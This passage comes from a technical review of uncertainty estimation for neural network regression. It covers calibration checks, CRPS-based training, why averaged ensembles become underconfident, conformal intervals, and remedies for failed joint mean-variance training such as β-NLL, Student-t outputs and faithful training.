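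Even a perfectly calibrated model has gaps on a finite test set. The smallest dataset has only about 21 test examples, so the observed coverage of correct 95% intervals has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore compared the networks' gaps with simulated gaps from a perfectly calibrated model. They reported rejecting calibration on 11 of the 57 datasets, but also that most datasets had a p-value of zero, which would mean rejecting it on most of them. The number of miscalibrated networks is therefore unclear, although their plots and text both show that many had large gaps.

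Correcting predictions after training gave significantly better calibration than penalizing miscalibration during training. The corrections worsened the other scores by an amount that depended on how the user drew the curve $R$. A step function has no density between its steps, so the NLL becomes infinite. Joining the points with straight lines raised the NLL substantially, while a smooth curve raised it much less. Combining a penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen the NLL and CRPS.

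Dheur and Ben Taieb also tested Kuleshov and colleagues' shortcut of recalibrating on the training set, which left 80% of the data for training instead of 65%. The forecasts were narrower, but calibration was significantly worse than with held-out data, though still better than with the penalties.

A follow-up moved the correction into training. With $\phi$ for the slope of the curve $R$, the NLL of a recalibrated forecast is

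$$-\ln f'(y\,|\,x)=-\ln f(y\,|\,x)-\ln\phi\big(F(y\,|\,x)\big)$$

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, minimised this whole expression, re-estimating $\phi$ from each batch of 512 examples, and recalibrated once more on held-out data at the end. Each training step took nearly twice as long. The method gave a significantly better NLL than ordinary training, with or without later recalibration, and was as well calibrated as the other recalibrated networks. The CRPS did not change significantly. The improvement over ordinary training was clearest for networks that predict a single Gaussian. It was no longer significant with mixtures of ten Gaussians, presumably because the mixture could already represent most shapes.

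In this second study, all the corrections made the forecasts narrower on average, so Dheur and Ben Taieb concluded that the uncorrected networks had been underconfident. Neural networks are more often described as overconfident. Early stopping limits how closely a network fits its training targets, and a mixture that has not finished training can easily be too wide.

### Training on the CRPS

A network can also minimise the CRPS instead of the NLL. For a Gaussian with $z=r/\sigma$, differentiating the closed form gives

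$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu}=1-2\Phi(z),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}$$

Both derivatives are bounded. The first always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the corresponding NLL gradient, $-r/\sigma^2$, can be arbitrarily large. If two examples both have an error of 1 but have predicted standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the gradient for the mean is 16 times larger for the first example under the NLL, but only 2.5 times larger under the CRPS. Noisy examples therefore have more relative influence under the CRPS, and a single large error with a small predicted standard deviation cannot dominate a training step.

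When the network fits a target exactly ($r=0$), the CRPS still decreases as the variance shrinks, because it equals $0.234\,\sigma$, which is lowest at $\sigma=0$. But if the network outputs $\ln\sigma$, the CRPS gradient with respect to that output is also $0.234\,\sigma$, so it approaches zero as $\sigma$ shrinks, whereas the NLL gradient stays at 1.

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, trained Gaussian networks this way to correct temperature forecasts for 537 German weather stations. They knew of only one earlier network trained on the CRPS. The inputs summarised 50 runs of a weather model, made 48 hours ahead, and described each station. They trained on 2015 alone or on 2007 to 2015, and tested on 182,218 observations from 2016:

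| Forecast | CRPS, trained on 2015 | CRPS, trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model runs, uncorrected | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Best statistical method (a linear model for each station) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The spread of the original runs was about half of their typical error. The corrected forecasts had a spread-to-error ratio of 0.95, though their histograms still showed small departures from calibration. This is strong evidence that a CRPS-trained network can be close to calibrated when it has plenty of data, but it does not show that the loss was responsible. Rasp and Lerch did not report results for the same network trained on the NLL. The best statistical method used the NLL, but it also differed from the network in most other ways, and scoring by CRPS favours a model trained to minimise it.

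Dheur and Ben Taieb trained the same mixture networks with each loss. They recommended both losses as reasonable choices, each with a different calibration penalty, so their results do not show that either is better in general.

In weather forecasting, CRPS training has become standard. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) still used Rasp and Lerch's network as a leading benchmark. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes the approach as widely applied and says its main disadvantage is that it needs larger training sets with more complex networks.

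### Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Averaging can spoil the calibration of good networks. Let an ensemble have $M$ members with means $\mu_m$, and let $\mu_*$ be the average of those means. For any target $y$,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-\mu_m)^2=(y-\mu_*)^2+D,\qquad D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

Suppose each member's predicted variance matches its own expected squared error. The average predicted variance is then the ensemble's expected squared error plus the expected disagreement $D$. The deep-ensemble formula adds the disagreement again:

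$$\mathbb E[\sigma_*^2]=\mathbb E\big[(y-\mu_*)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E[D]$$

The ensemble's variance is therefore too large by twice the expected disagreement. Averaging makes the mean more accurate but widens the predictive distribution.

For example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and each of five ensemble members adds an independent error of variance 0.5. Each member correctly predicts a variance of 1.5. The average of their means has an expected squared error of 1.1, but the ensemble adds the expected disagreement of 0.4 to the members' 1.5 and predicts a variance of 1.9. Its nominal 95% intervals therefore cover about 99% of the targets. The predicted variance is 1.4 times the expected squared error with two members, 1.7 times with five and 1.9 times with ten.

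Heskes avoided most of this problem by subtracting the disagreement from the held-out errors before fitting the noise. Ordinary deep ensembles do not subtract it, but their members are rarely calibrated. If the members in the example predicted only the noise variance of 1, the ensemble would predict 1.4, still more than the true squared error of 1.1. But if the members also shared an error of variance 0.3, which does not show up in their disagreement, the true squared error would be 1.4 too. An ensemble can therefore be calibrated because adding too much variance for disagreement offsets leaving out the shared error.

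In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) estimated the aerodynamic performance of a missile. As predicted, their ensembles became more underconfident as they added networks, and they applied a correction after training. In classification, *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaging 30 networks also lowered confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident but usually harms calibration when they are already calibrated. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) confirmed this with image classifiers and recommended calibrating the ensemble's prediction instead of its members. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also stresses that calibrating each member does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. For regression, the corresponding rule is to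 average the members first, then fit the scaling factor to the combined variance.

Another option is to average the quantiles instead of the densities. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. Averaging the quantiles of Gaussians gives another Gaussian, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members'. For example, two Gaussians centred at 7 and 10, each with standard deviation 1, combine into one centred at 8.5 with standard deviation 1. Averaging their densities instead gives a standard deviation of 1.80.

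Rasp and Lerch averaged the distribution parameters predicted by ten networks, which amounts to averaging quantiles. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) did the same, because averaging probabilities is known to give underconfident forecasts. In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), Schulz and Lerch compared the two approaches in simulations and on wind gusts, and found that averaging quantiles performed better. Their most flexible version of quantile averaging also fits a shift and a common weight on validation data.

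Averaging quantiles removes only one of the two extra terms. In the example with five members, the predicted variance would be 1.5, still above 1.1. Averaging quantiles also discards the disagreement between the networks, so the predictive distribution no longer widens where scarce data make them disagree.

### Conformal intervals

*Conformal prediction* gives intervals with a coverage guarantee that holds even for a finite amount of data. One version uses the predicted mean and standard deviation. For each of $n$ held-out examples, the user calculates the scaled error

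$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)}$$

and sorts these scores. For 95% intervals, let $q$ be the score in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. The interval for a new input is $\mu(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 held-out examples, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among theirs, so the chance that it is no larger than $q$ is 95 in 100 (ties can only raise it). This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but a change in the source breaks it. The noise need not be Gaussian, and the predicted mean and variance need not be accurate. With fewer than 19 held-out examples, the required position is beyond the largest score, so the interval is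 infinitely wide.

Conformal scaling resembles variance scaling, with $q$ in place of $1.96\sqrt k$. Because $q$ depends on how the scores rank, a single enormous score barely changes it. But conformal scaling corrects one interval at a time, whereas variance scaling gives a complete distribution. Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that Kuleshov and colleagues' method is also a form of conformal prediction if the user divides by $n+1$ instead of $n$ when calculating $R$. They thought this explained why corrections after training gave the best calibration in their comparison.

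The guaranteed coverage is an average over possible held-out sets and over inputs. With a particular set of 99 examples, coverage would typically be between about 93% and 97%. In the example with noise of 1 and 3, a constant $\sigma(x)$ leads to intervals of about ±4.93, with coverage of 100% in the low-noise half and 90% in the high-noise half. With the correct standard deviations, $q$ is about 1.96 and coverage is 95% in both halves. The guarantee holds with either choice of $\sigma(x)$, so the coverage for particular inputs depends on how well the network has learned the variance.

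More calibration data cannot fully solve this. When inputs vary continuously, the held-out data may contain no example at exactly the input of interest, and the noise there could differ from the noise nearby. Dheur and Ben Taieb cite a theoretical result by Foygel Barber and colleagues that a model cannot learn the exact distribution at each input from finite data without strong assumptions.

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) used 22,872 measurements to predict the critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a heated tube effectively. Two physical mechanisms produce it, and prediction errors vary differently under each. They concluded that conformal prediction ensured calibration, while networks that learned the uncertainty during training adapted better to the different conditions.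 The two approaches can be combined, since a learned standard deviation can supply the $\sigma(x)$ that scales a conformal interval. But the measurements come from dozens of experiments over 70 years, so a guarantee based on a random sample of them would not automatically extend to a new experiment.

### What a test set can hide

Real datasets contain one target for each input but not the true mean or noise. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes argued that the usual tests can therefore select the wrong method. They proposed generating many datasets from a known function and known noise, training on each, and measuring coverage separately at every input. They scored methods by the average squared difference between this coverage and the intended level, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

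In one experiment the noise had a standard deviation of $0.1+x^2$, but both methods tested, Heskes's bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout, assumed constant noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, their nominal 90% intervals covered 86% and 83% of the test targets, respectively. The bootstrap's overall coverage was slightly closer to 90%, but dropout did better when the intervals were scored input by input, with 0.005 against 0.011 for the bootstrap (lower is better).

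Dropout's overall shortfall of seven percentage points contributes $0.07^2=0.0049$, almost its whole score, so its intervals were too narrow by a similar amount nearly everywhere. Widening them all by one factor would have corrected most of the error. The bootstrap's shortfall contributes only 0.0016. The rest of the bootstrap's score comes from intervals that were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, and scaling them all by one factor can't correct both.

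Coverage of new targets is an even weaker test of model uncertainty. When most of the spread is noise, intervals can cover the right share of targets even if the uncertainty about the mean is badly wrong. In another simulation, the training inputs formed two clusters with few points between them. The bootstrap's uncertainty about the mean grew in the gap, as it should, while dropout's shrank. Yet the coverage of nominal 80% intervals was closer to 80% with dropout (83.1%) than with the bootstrap (86.8%).

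Even if the true function were known, a single dataset would not be enough to test whether a method's uncertainty about the mean is calibrated. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, and a method gives a correct 95% interval for its slope. In 95 datasets out of 100, the band contains the true line at every input, and in the other five it misses the line everywhere except the origin. A single dataset therefore gives a coverage of either 100% or 0%, although the method is calibrated. Errors in the mean at different inputs come from the same weights, so even thousands of test points from one training run are not independent tests.

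To make simulations more realistic, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the Boston housing data and treated its predictions as the true mean. They fitted a second forest to the squared errors of the first and treated its predictions as the true noise variance. They then trained networks on new targets simulated from this mean and variance at the original inputs. Overall coverage of the 80% intervals was close to 80% in most runs, though somewhat high, but at almost every individual input the intervals were too wide or too narrow. The input-by-input scores of 0.034 for the bootstrap and 0.029 for dropout correspond to typical coverage errors of 18 and 17 percentage points. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* applied the same approach to other standard benchmarks.

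Such simulations are only as realistic as the functions used to generate them. The noise is Gaussian, so they cannot show how well a method works with heavy-tailed noise. The second forest also learns from the first one's training errors, so the simulated noise is probably smaller than the real noise. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding errors that an average hides, while checking the overall size of the predicted variances still requires real held-out data.

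## 2018 to 2023: failures of joint training and the losses proposed to repair them

Variance scaling doesn't change the predicted mean, so it cannot help if training on the NLL has made the mean inaccurate. Nix and Weigend warned of this problem in 1994, but deep ensembles and many other modern methods train the mean and variance together from the start. From 2018, several groups documented the failure and proposed new losses or training procedures, although by 2026 some researchers doubted that it is common.

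### A sine curve that the network does not learn

Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on the curve $y=0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates, while one trained with the Gaussian NLL still missed part of the curve after ten million. They repeated the NLL runs with other random starting weights and other optimisers, but no optimiser setting brought the RMSE below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. For comparison, a flat line at zero has an RMSE of 0.28.

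The NLL is lowest at the true mean and variance, so the difficulty is reaching them by gradient descent. Seitzer and colleagues identified two causes.

One reason joint training can fail is that an untrained network can bend its output only gently. When trained on several periods of a sine, it first learns a nearly straight line and a variance that matches the errors around it. The targets lie above and below this line about equally often, so their gradients cancel and the line stays where it is. To fit the curve, the network needs hidden units whose slopes change over short distances. Seitzer and colleagues measured this change during training and found that it grew in the part of the range that the network later fitted, but stayed low where the network remained stuck.

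The other cause is that the gradient for the mean, $-r/\sigma^2$, has the variance in its denominator. Suppose the network fits one point well, with an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01, and another badly, with an error of 1 and a predicted variance of 1. The gradients have sizes $0.1/0.01=10$ and $1/1=1$, so the well-fitted point moves the mean ten times as strongly as the badly fitted one. In general, when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error, the gradient has size $1/|r|$, so larger errors produce smaller corrections.

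A network trained with squared error also starts from a nearly straight line, but the badly fitted points keep their full weight, so small random differences between batches eventually bend the line. Under the NLL, the weights become more unequal as training proceeds. The variance can fall to the noise variance of 0.0001 where the network fits the sine, but it is about 0.08 where the network predicts a flat line, so each unit of error there counts 800 times less. Seitzer and colleagues compared this to sampling the badly fitted points less often. In their example, the effective probability of drawing such a point fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

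### β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy was to multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta=\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The brackets stand for a *stop-gradient*, which means that the program uses the value inside them but treats it as a constant when it calculates derivatives. The gradients are therefore the usual ones multiplied by $\sigma^{2\beta}$:

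$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{r}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}},\qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-r^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0$, the loss is the ordinary NLL. With $\beta=0.5$, the gradient for the mean is $-r/\sigma$, which has size 1 for both points in the example ($0.1/0.1$ and $1/1$). With $\beta=1$, the variance cancels and leaves $-r$, the gradient of squared error, which has sizes 0.1 and 1 for the two points. For every $\beta$, the gradient for the variance is still zero at $\sigma^2=r^2$.

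Without the stop-gradient, the loss for $\beta=1$ would be $\tfrac12\sigma^2\ln\sigma^2+\tfrac12r^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma^2=1/e\approx0.37$ whatever the error is, so the predicted variance would not depend on the noise. Because of the extra factor, the value of $L_\beta$ does not measure how good the predictions are, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

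With $\beta=0.5$, networks of various sizes learned the sine without difficulty. The network trained with the NLL had the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on five of 12 UCI datasets. The count rose to seven with $\beta=0.5$ and to all 12 with squared error. The largest improvements came on datasets with little noise. On Naval, for example, the RMSE was 0.0021 with the NLL, 0.0006 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.0004 with squared error.

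β-NLL did not improve every result. On Yacht, which has only 308 examples, $\beta=0.5$ raised the RMSE from 1.22 to 2.35. On the task of estimating distances in indoor photographs, it lowered the RMSE only from 0.385 to 0.379 and worsened the test NLL from 4.52 to 7.50. β-NLL adds almost no computation, but the user has to choose $\beta$. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with 0.5. They found that results at this value were much less sensitive to other settings, such as network size, than results with the ordinary NLL.

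### Student-t likelihoods

Very small variances also make training unstable. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation* (2018), studied this in a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses each example to a few numbers and then uses them to predict a mean and variance for each original value. On records of email traffic, the training loss repeatedly jumped. In one jump they examined, the loss rose most for examples with tiny predicted variances, for which even a small error adds a lot to the loss.

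Their solution was to treat the precision, $1/\sigma^2$, as uncertain. If it follows a Gamma distribution whose two parameters depend on the input, averaging the Gaussian density over all possible precisions gives a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. Its NLL and the gradient for the mean are

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\frac{\nu+1}{2}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda r^2}{\nu}\Big)-\tfrac12\ln\lambda+c(\nu),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{(\nu+1)\lambda r}{\nu+\lambda r^2}$$

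The network outputs $\lambda$, which acts as the precision, and $\nu$, which makes the tails heavier as it decreases. The term $c(\nu)$ does not depend on the error. If the network predicts errors of about 0.01, so that $\lambda=10{,}000$, but the actual error is 1, the squared-error term of the Gaussian NLL is 5,000 and its gradient with respect to the mean has size 10,000. For the same error with $\nu=3$, the logarithmic term of the Student-t loss is 16 and its gradient has size 4.

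The Student-t output greatly improved the average test NLL on three of five datasets, for instance from −45.4 to −77.0 on Aloi, a set of image features. It made no significant difference on the other two, where Gaussian training was already stable.

Takahashi and colleagues also tried adding a fixed penalty $b/\sigma^2$ to the Gaussian loss. For a residual $r$, the best variance is then $r^2+2b$, which is at least $2b$. They had scaled the data to a variance of 1, so $b=1$ forced every predicted variance to be at least twice that of the data. The NLL on Aloi rose to 38.2. With 27 values per example and variances of at least 2, it could not have been below 34. With $b=0.001$, the training loss became unstable again on the same three datasets. The Student-t output avoids tuning $b$ and adds little computation.

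The Student-t's heavier tails do not fix the weighting that stopped the network from learning the sine. For any $\nu$, the loss on an example with error $r$ is lowest at $\lambda=1/r^2$, where the gradient with respect to the mean has size $1/|r|$, exactly as for a Gaussian. In Seitzer and colleagues' tests, the RMSE on the Energy dataset was 2.26 with a Student-t output and 2.25 with a Gaussian one. If the mean fits a target exactly, the loss still falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows, because $-\tfrac12\ln\lambda$ has no lower bound.

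### Priors on the variance

Stirn and Knowles (2020), in *Variational Variance*, added a prior that discourages extreme precisions. Their network outputs a mean and a Gamma distribution $q(\lambda\,|\,x)$ for the precision, and the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(y;\mu,\lambda)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\lambda\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\lambda)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. If the prior is a Gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$, the best $q$ for one example has an average precision of $(a+\tfrac12)/(b+\tfrac12r^2)$. Even for an exact fit, this cannot exceed $(a+\tfrac12)/b$, so the variance no longer shrinks to zero.

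A badly chosen prior continues to distort the variances here even as the dataset grows, because every example has its own precision and its own penalty. In most Bayesian models, the prior's influence fades with more data. The most successful of the several priors that Stirn and Knowles compared was a mixture of Gamma distributions whose parameters the network learns and whose weights depend on the input. It had the best likelihood on five of ten UCI datasets. Such priors require random sampling at every training step, and Seitzer and colleagues reported that one version roughly doubled training time.

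### Accuracy of the mean against likelihood

Seitzer and colleagues compared all these losses. The table shows their results for Energy and ObjectSlide, a simulated task of predicting how an object will move when an agent acts on it. Lower values are better throughout.

| Training loss | Energy: RMSE | Energy: NLL | ObjectSlide: RMSE | ObjectSlide: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 2.25 | 3.22 | 0.0192 | −7.97 |
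| β-NLL, $\beta=0.5$ | 1.12 | 2.41 | 0.0064 | −9.28 |
| β-NLL, $\beta=1$ | 1.54 | 3.37 | 0.0074 | −6.58 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | – | 0.0068 | – |
| Student-t | 2.26 | 2.46 | 0.0155 | −11.30 |
| Fixed mixture prior | 1.29 | 4.29 | 0.0039 | −3.79 |
| Learned mixture prior | 1.08 | 1.91 | 0.0280 | −10.13 |

On Energy, the learned prior did slightly better than β-NLL on both measures, but on ObjectSlide it had the worst RMSE. The fixed prior had the lowest RMSE on ObjectSlide but the worst NLL. The Student-t output had the best NLL there, although its RMSE was more than twice that of β-NLL. It also had the best or tied-best likelihood on ten of the 12 UCI datasets, compared with five for β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$. Seitzer and colleagues suggested that uncertainty about the variance reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate of it.

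The NLL and RMSE diverge because they weight improvements differently. If the predicted standard deviation matches the typical error $s$ at each input, the average NLL is the average of $\ln s$ plus a constant. Suppose 90% of the examples are easy and 10% are hard. Making the errors on the easy examples ten times smaller lowers the average NLL by 2.07, while making the errors on the hard ones ten times larger raises it by only 0.23. But the RMSE depends mainly on the largest errors, so it could rise almost tenfold. A network with limited capacity can therefore improve its NLL by fitting easy examples more closely at the expense of hard ones.

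Whether this is acceptable depends on why the examples are difficult. If they are noisy, extra capacity would be wasted on them. On ObjectSlide, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples to which the NLL-trained network had given a high variance were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions the model was supposed to learn.

Stirn and Knowles found a more extreme conflict between likelihood and image quality when they trained variational autoencoders on small pictures of clothing. A Student-t output improved the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from −2,154 to −3,135, but the predicted images were unrecognisable. Fixing every variance at 0.001 gave the sharpest images but a much worse NLL of 1,452.

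### Split training and local sampling

In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) started from the fact that a single observation isn't enough to estimate both a mean and a variance. Networks usually train on small random batches, in which most points have no close neighbours. Detlefsen et al. argued that such a point helps to fit the mean but contains almost no information about the variance unless the mean is already known.

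Detlefsen and colleagues made two changes to training. *Local sampling* picks a random point and fills the batch from its nearest neighbours, so that each batch has several targets for estimating the variance in one region. Points that are neighbours of many others enter batches more often, so the method divides each point's loss by its probability of entering a batch. This keeps the average gradient the same as with ordinary batches, but Detlefsen and colleagues measured less random variation in the variance network's gradients. *Split training* fits only the mean for the first half of training, then alternates between updating the mean and updating the variance every few batches.

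The full method also used a Student-t output and a rule that, far from the training data, moves the variance towards a preset value. Detlefsen and colleagues reported that it had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 datasets, with RMSEs similar to those of other networks. When they tested the parts separately on four datasets, local sampling and the Student-t output helped most.

The size of these gains is doubtful. On the Power plant dataset, their method had an NLL of 1.19 and an RMSE of 4.12, while their ordinary mean-variance network had an NLL of 4.26 and an RMSE of 4.23. A constant variance would give an NLL of about 2.85 with either RMSE, and ordinary mean-variance networks scored about 2.8 in other groups' tests. When Stirn and Knowles ran the full method, it had a worse NLL than an ordinary mean-variance network on all ten of their datasets. On images, they found that the rule for distant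 inputs had replaced the learned variances with the preset one. They also found that the code for one of the demonstrations omitted the factor ½ before $\ln\sigma^2$, so the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2=r^2/2$, half the correct variance.

The search for neighbours also requires computation that grows with the square of the number of examples. On the smallest datasets, training took about as long as for an ordinary network, but on Year, the largest, it took 2,454 seconds, compared with 139 for the ordinary network. Detlefsen and colleagues warned that distances between inputs may mean little when there are very many input variables.

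*Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) also keeps the variance in a separate network, which it trains together with a Bayesian network that supplies the mean and the model uncertainty. This method improved the estimated mean and separated the two kinds of uncertainty, including on a dataset with known noise.

### Keeping the variance out of the shared layers

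With $\beta=1$, the gradient for the mean output is the same as with squared error, but the RMSE on Energy was 1.54 instead of 0.92. One likely reason is that the mean and the variance usually share hidden layers, and the variance's gradient changes those layers too. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, removed this influence. If $z$ is the output of the shared layers, their loss for one target is

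$$L=\tfrac12\big(y-\mu(z)\big)^2+\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2(\lfloor z\rfloor)+\frac{\big(y-\lfloor\mu(z)\rfloor\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(\lfloor z\rfloor)}$$

The first term trains the mean and the shared layers. The others train only the variance head, because the stop-gradients prevent them from changing anything else. The mean and the shared layers therefore receive the same updates as under squared error, so with the same starting weights and order of examples, the network learns exactly the same mean as one without a variance output. Stirn and colleagues call a method with this property *faithful*.

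They also tested each half of the change separately. The table gives the RMSE on held-out data, with the targets scaled to have a variance of 1:

| Training method | Energy | Naval | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no variance output | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Gaussian NLL | 0.193 | 0.533 | 0.657 |
| β-NLL, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| β-NLL, $\beta=1$ | 0.168 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
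| Squared-error gradient for the mean only | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| Blocked variance gradient only | 0.193 | 0.581 | 0.454 |
| Both changes | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

Training the mean with only the squared-error gradient does poorly on Naval because the gradient for the variance can dominate the shared layers. The gradient for the mean is about as large as the errors, which can be as small as 0.025, while the NLL gradient for the logarithm of the variance is typically about 0.7, however small the errors are. β-NLL with $\beta=1$ multiplies this gradient by $\sigma^2$, which makes it negligible on such data.

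However, that factor can harm the variances. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 and the error is 0.02, the variance should be four times larger. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the log variance is −1.5, but $\beta=1$ shrinks it to −0.00015, so training may never correct the variance. On the Carbon dataset, where predictions are very accurate, the held-out NLL was about 98,000 with $\beta=1$, compared with 9.5 for the faithful network and −3.9 for the ordinary one.

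Stirn and colleagues counted their method as best or tied for best in calibration on 8 of 11 datasets. They excluded any competitor whose mean was significantly worse than that of the network without a variance output, which ruled out the network trained with the ordinary NLL on most datasets. A faithful mean does not guarantee good variances. On Boston housing, the NLL was 17.4 for the faithful network and 2.0 for the ordinary one. A constant variance of 1 would have given 0.97.

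The method adds no extra setting and needs slightly less computation. When the network predicts a covariance matrix for several targets, the method avoids inverting that matrix to calculate the mean's gradient. However, the mean can never benefit from weighted regression. In one test, which involved predicting how well short RNA sequences guide a gene-silencing system to its target, $\beta=0.5$ had an RMSE of 0.272, against 0.279 for the faithful network. The variance head must also rely on features that the shared layers learned for the mean, a restriction that Nix and Weigend had avoided by giving the variance a separate hidden layer.

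### Natural parameters

A network can also describe the Gaussian by different numbers. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (2023), proposed its *natural parameters*,

$$\eta_1=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2},\qquad \eta_2=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) had already used a network of this kind, with one output for $\eta_1$ and another, $f_2$, that sets $\eta_2=-\tfrac12\exp(f_2)$ so that the variance stays positive. Apart from a constant, the loss is

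$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\eta_1y-\eta_2y^2-\frac{\eta_1^2}{4\eta_2}-\tfrac12\ln(-2\eta_2)$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\eta_1}=\mu-y,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\eta_2}=\mu^2+\sigma^2-y^2$$

The gradient for $\eta_1$ is the plain error, not divided by the variance. Because $\mu=\eta_1\sigma^2$, a step on $\eta_1$ with $\eta_2$ fixed moves the mean by the learning rate times $\sigma^2r$. For the two points used earlier, this is 0.001 and 1 times the learning rate, so the badly fitted point now has the larger effect.

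The disadvantage is that the two outputs no longer control the mean and variance separately. To narrow $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 without moving the mean, the network must also make $\eta_1$ a hundred times larger. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.01, $\eta_1$ is 20,000, and a 1% error in $\eta_1$ shifts the mean by two standard deviations.

*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks for particle physics, tested natural parameters on data without noise. The usual mean-and-variance loss gave the most accurate predictions, squared error was second, and natural parameters were last. In another test, the usual loss and natural parameters performed similarly, and squared error was worse. The usual loss can evidently improve the mean as well as damage it. Natural parameters add no computation and no setting to tune, but these results make them a poor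 choice when the errors can become very small.

### Warm-up and separate regularisation

Sluijterman and colleagues argued that the original 1994 advice, to fit the mean first with the variance held constant (a *warm-up*), already solved the problem. They repeated the sine experiment with 1,000 points between 0 and 10, and joint training failed as before. With a warm-up, the network learned the curve, although its predicted variance seemed to overfit slightly.

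Sluijterman and colleagues also proposed using different strengths of weight decay for the mean and the variance. The right strength depends on how smooth a function is, and the variance is often much smoother than the mean. With constant noise, for example, the variance is a flat line however complicated the mean is. Strong weight decay on the variance also keeps the network from assigning a high variance to only the region it has not fitted yet. With stronger decay on the variance than on the mean, the network learned the sine without a warm-up, which they could not achieve with equal decay.

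This requires separate subnetworks for the mean and the variance. The RMSE on two benchmark datasets shows how the measures combine:

| Training | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, equal weight decay | 2.20 | 8.87 |
| Joint, separate weight decay | 0.47 | 3.31 |
| Warm-up, equal weight decay | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Warm-up, separate weight decay | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Separate weight decay was enough on Energy, but Yacht also needed the warm-up. On Boston housing, neither measure improved the RMSE. Separate weight decay did not make the results significantly worse on any of the seven datasets.

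The main drawback is the extra tuning. With four candidate regularization strengths for the mean and four for the variance, there are 16 combinations to try instead of four. Sluijterman and colleagues chose among them by ten-fold cross-validation, nested inside another ten-fold cross-validation that tested the result, so each dataset required 1,600 training runs instead of 400. The best strength for the variance was usually equal to the best strength for the mean or ten times larger, so they suggest ten times as a default for anyone who cannot run the full search.

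### Rare targets

Some datasets contain very few examples of the targets that matter most. For example, photographs for estimating age include few very old people, and few heavily mutated versions of a virus protein still work. Errors on rare targets tend to be large, so the NLL gives those examples weak gradients.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reversed the weighting. They train the variance on the ordinary NLL with a stop-gradient on the mean, and train the mean on

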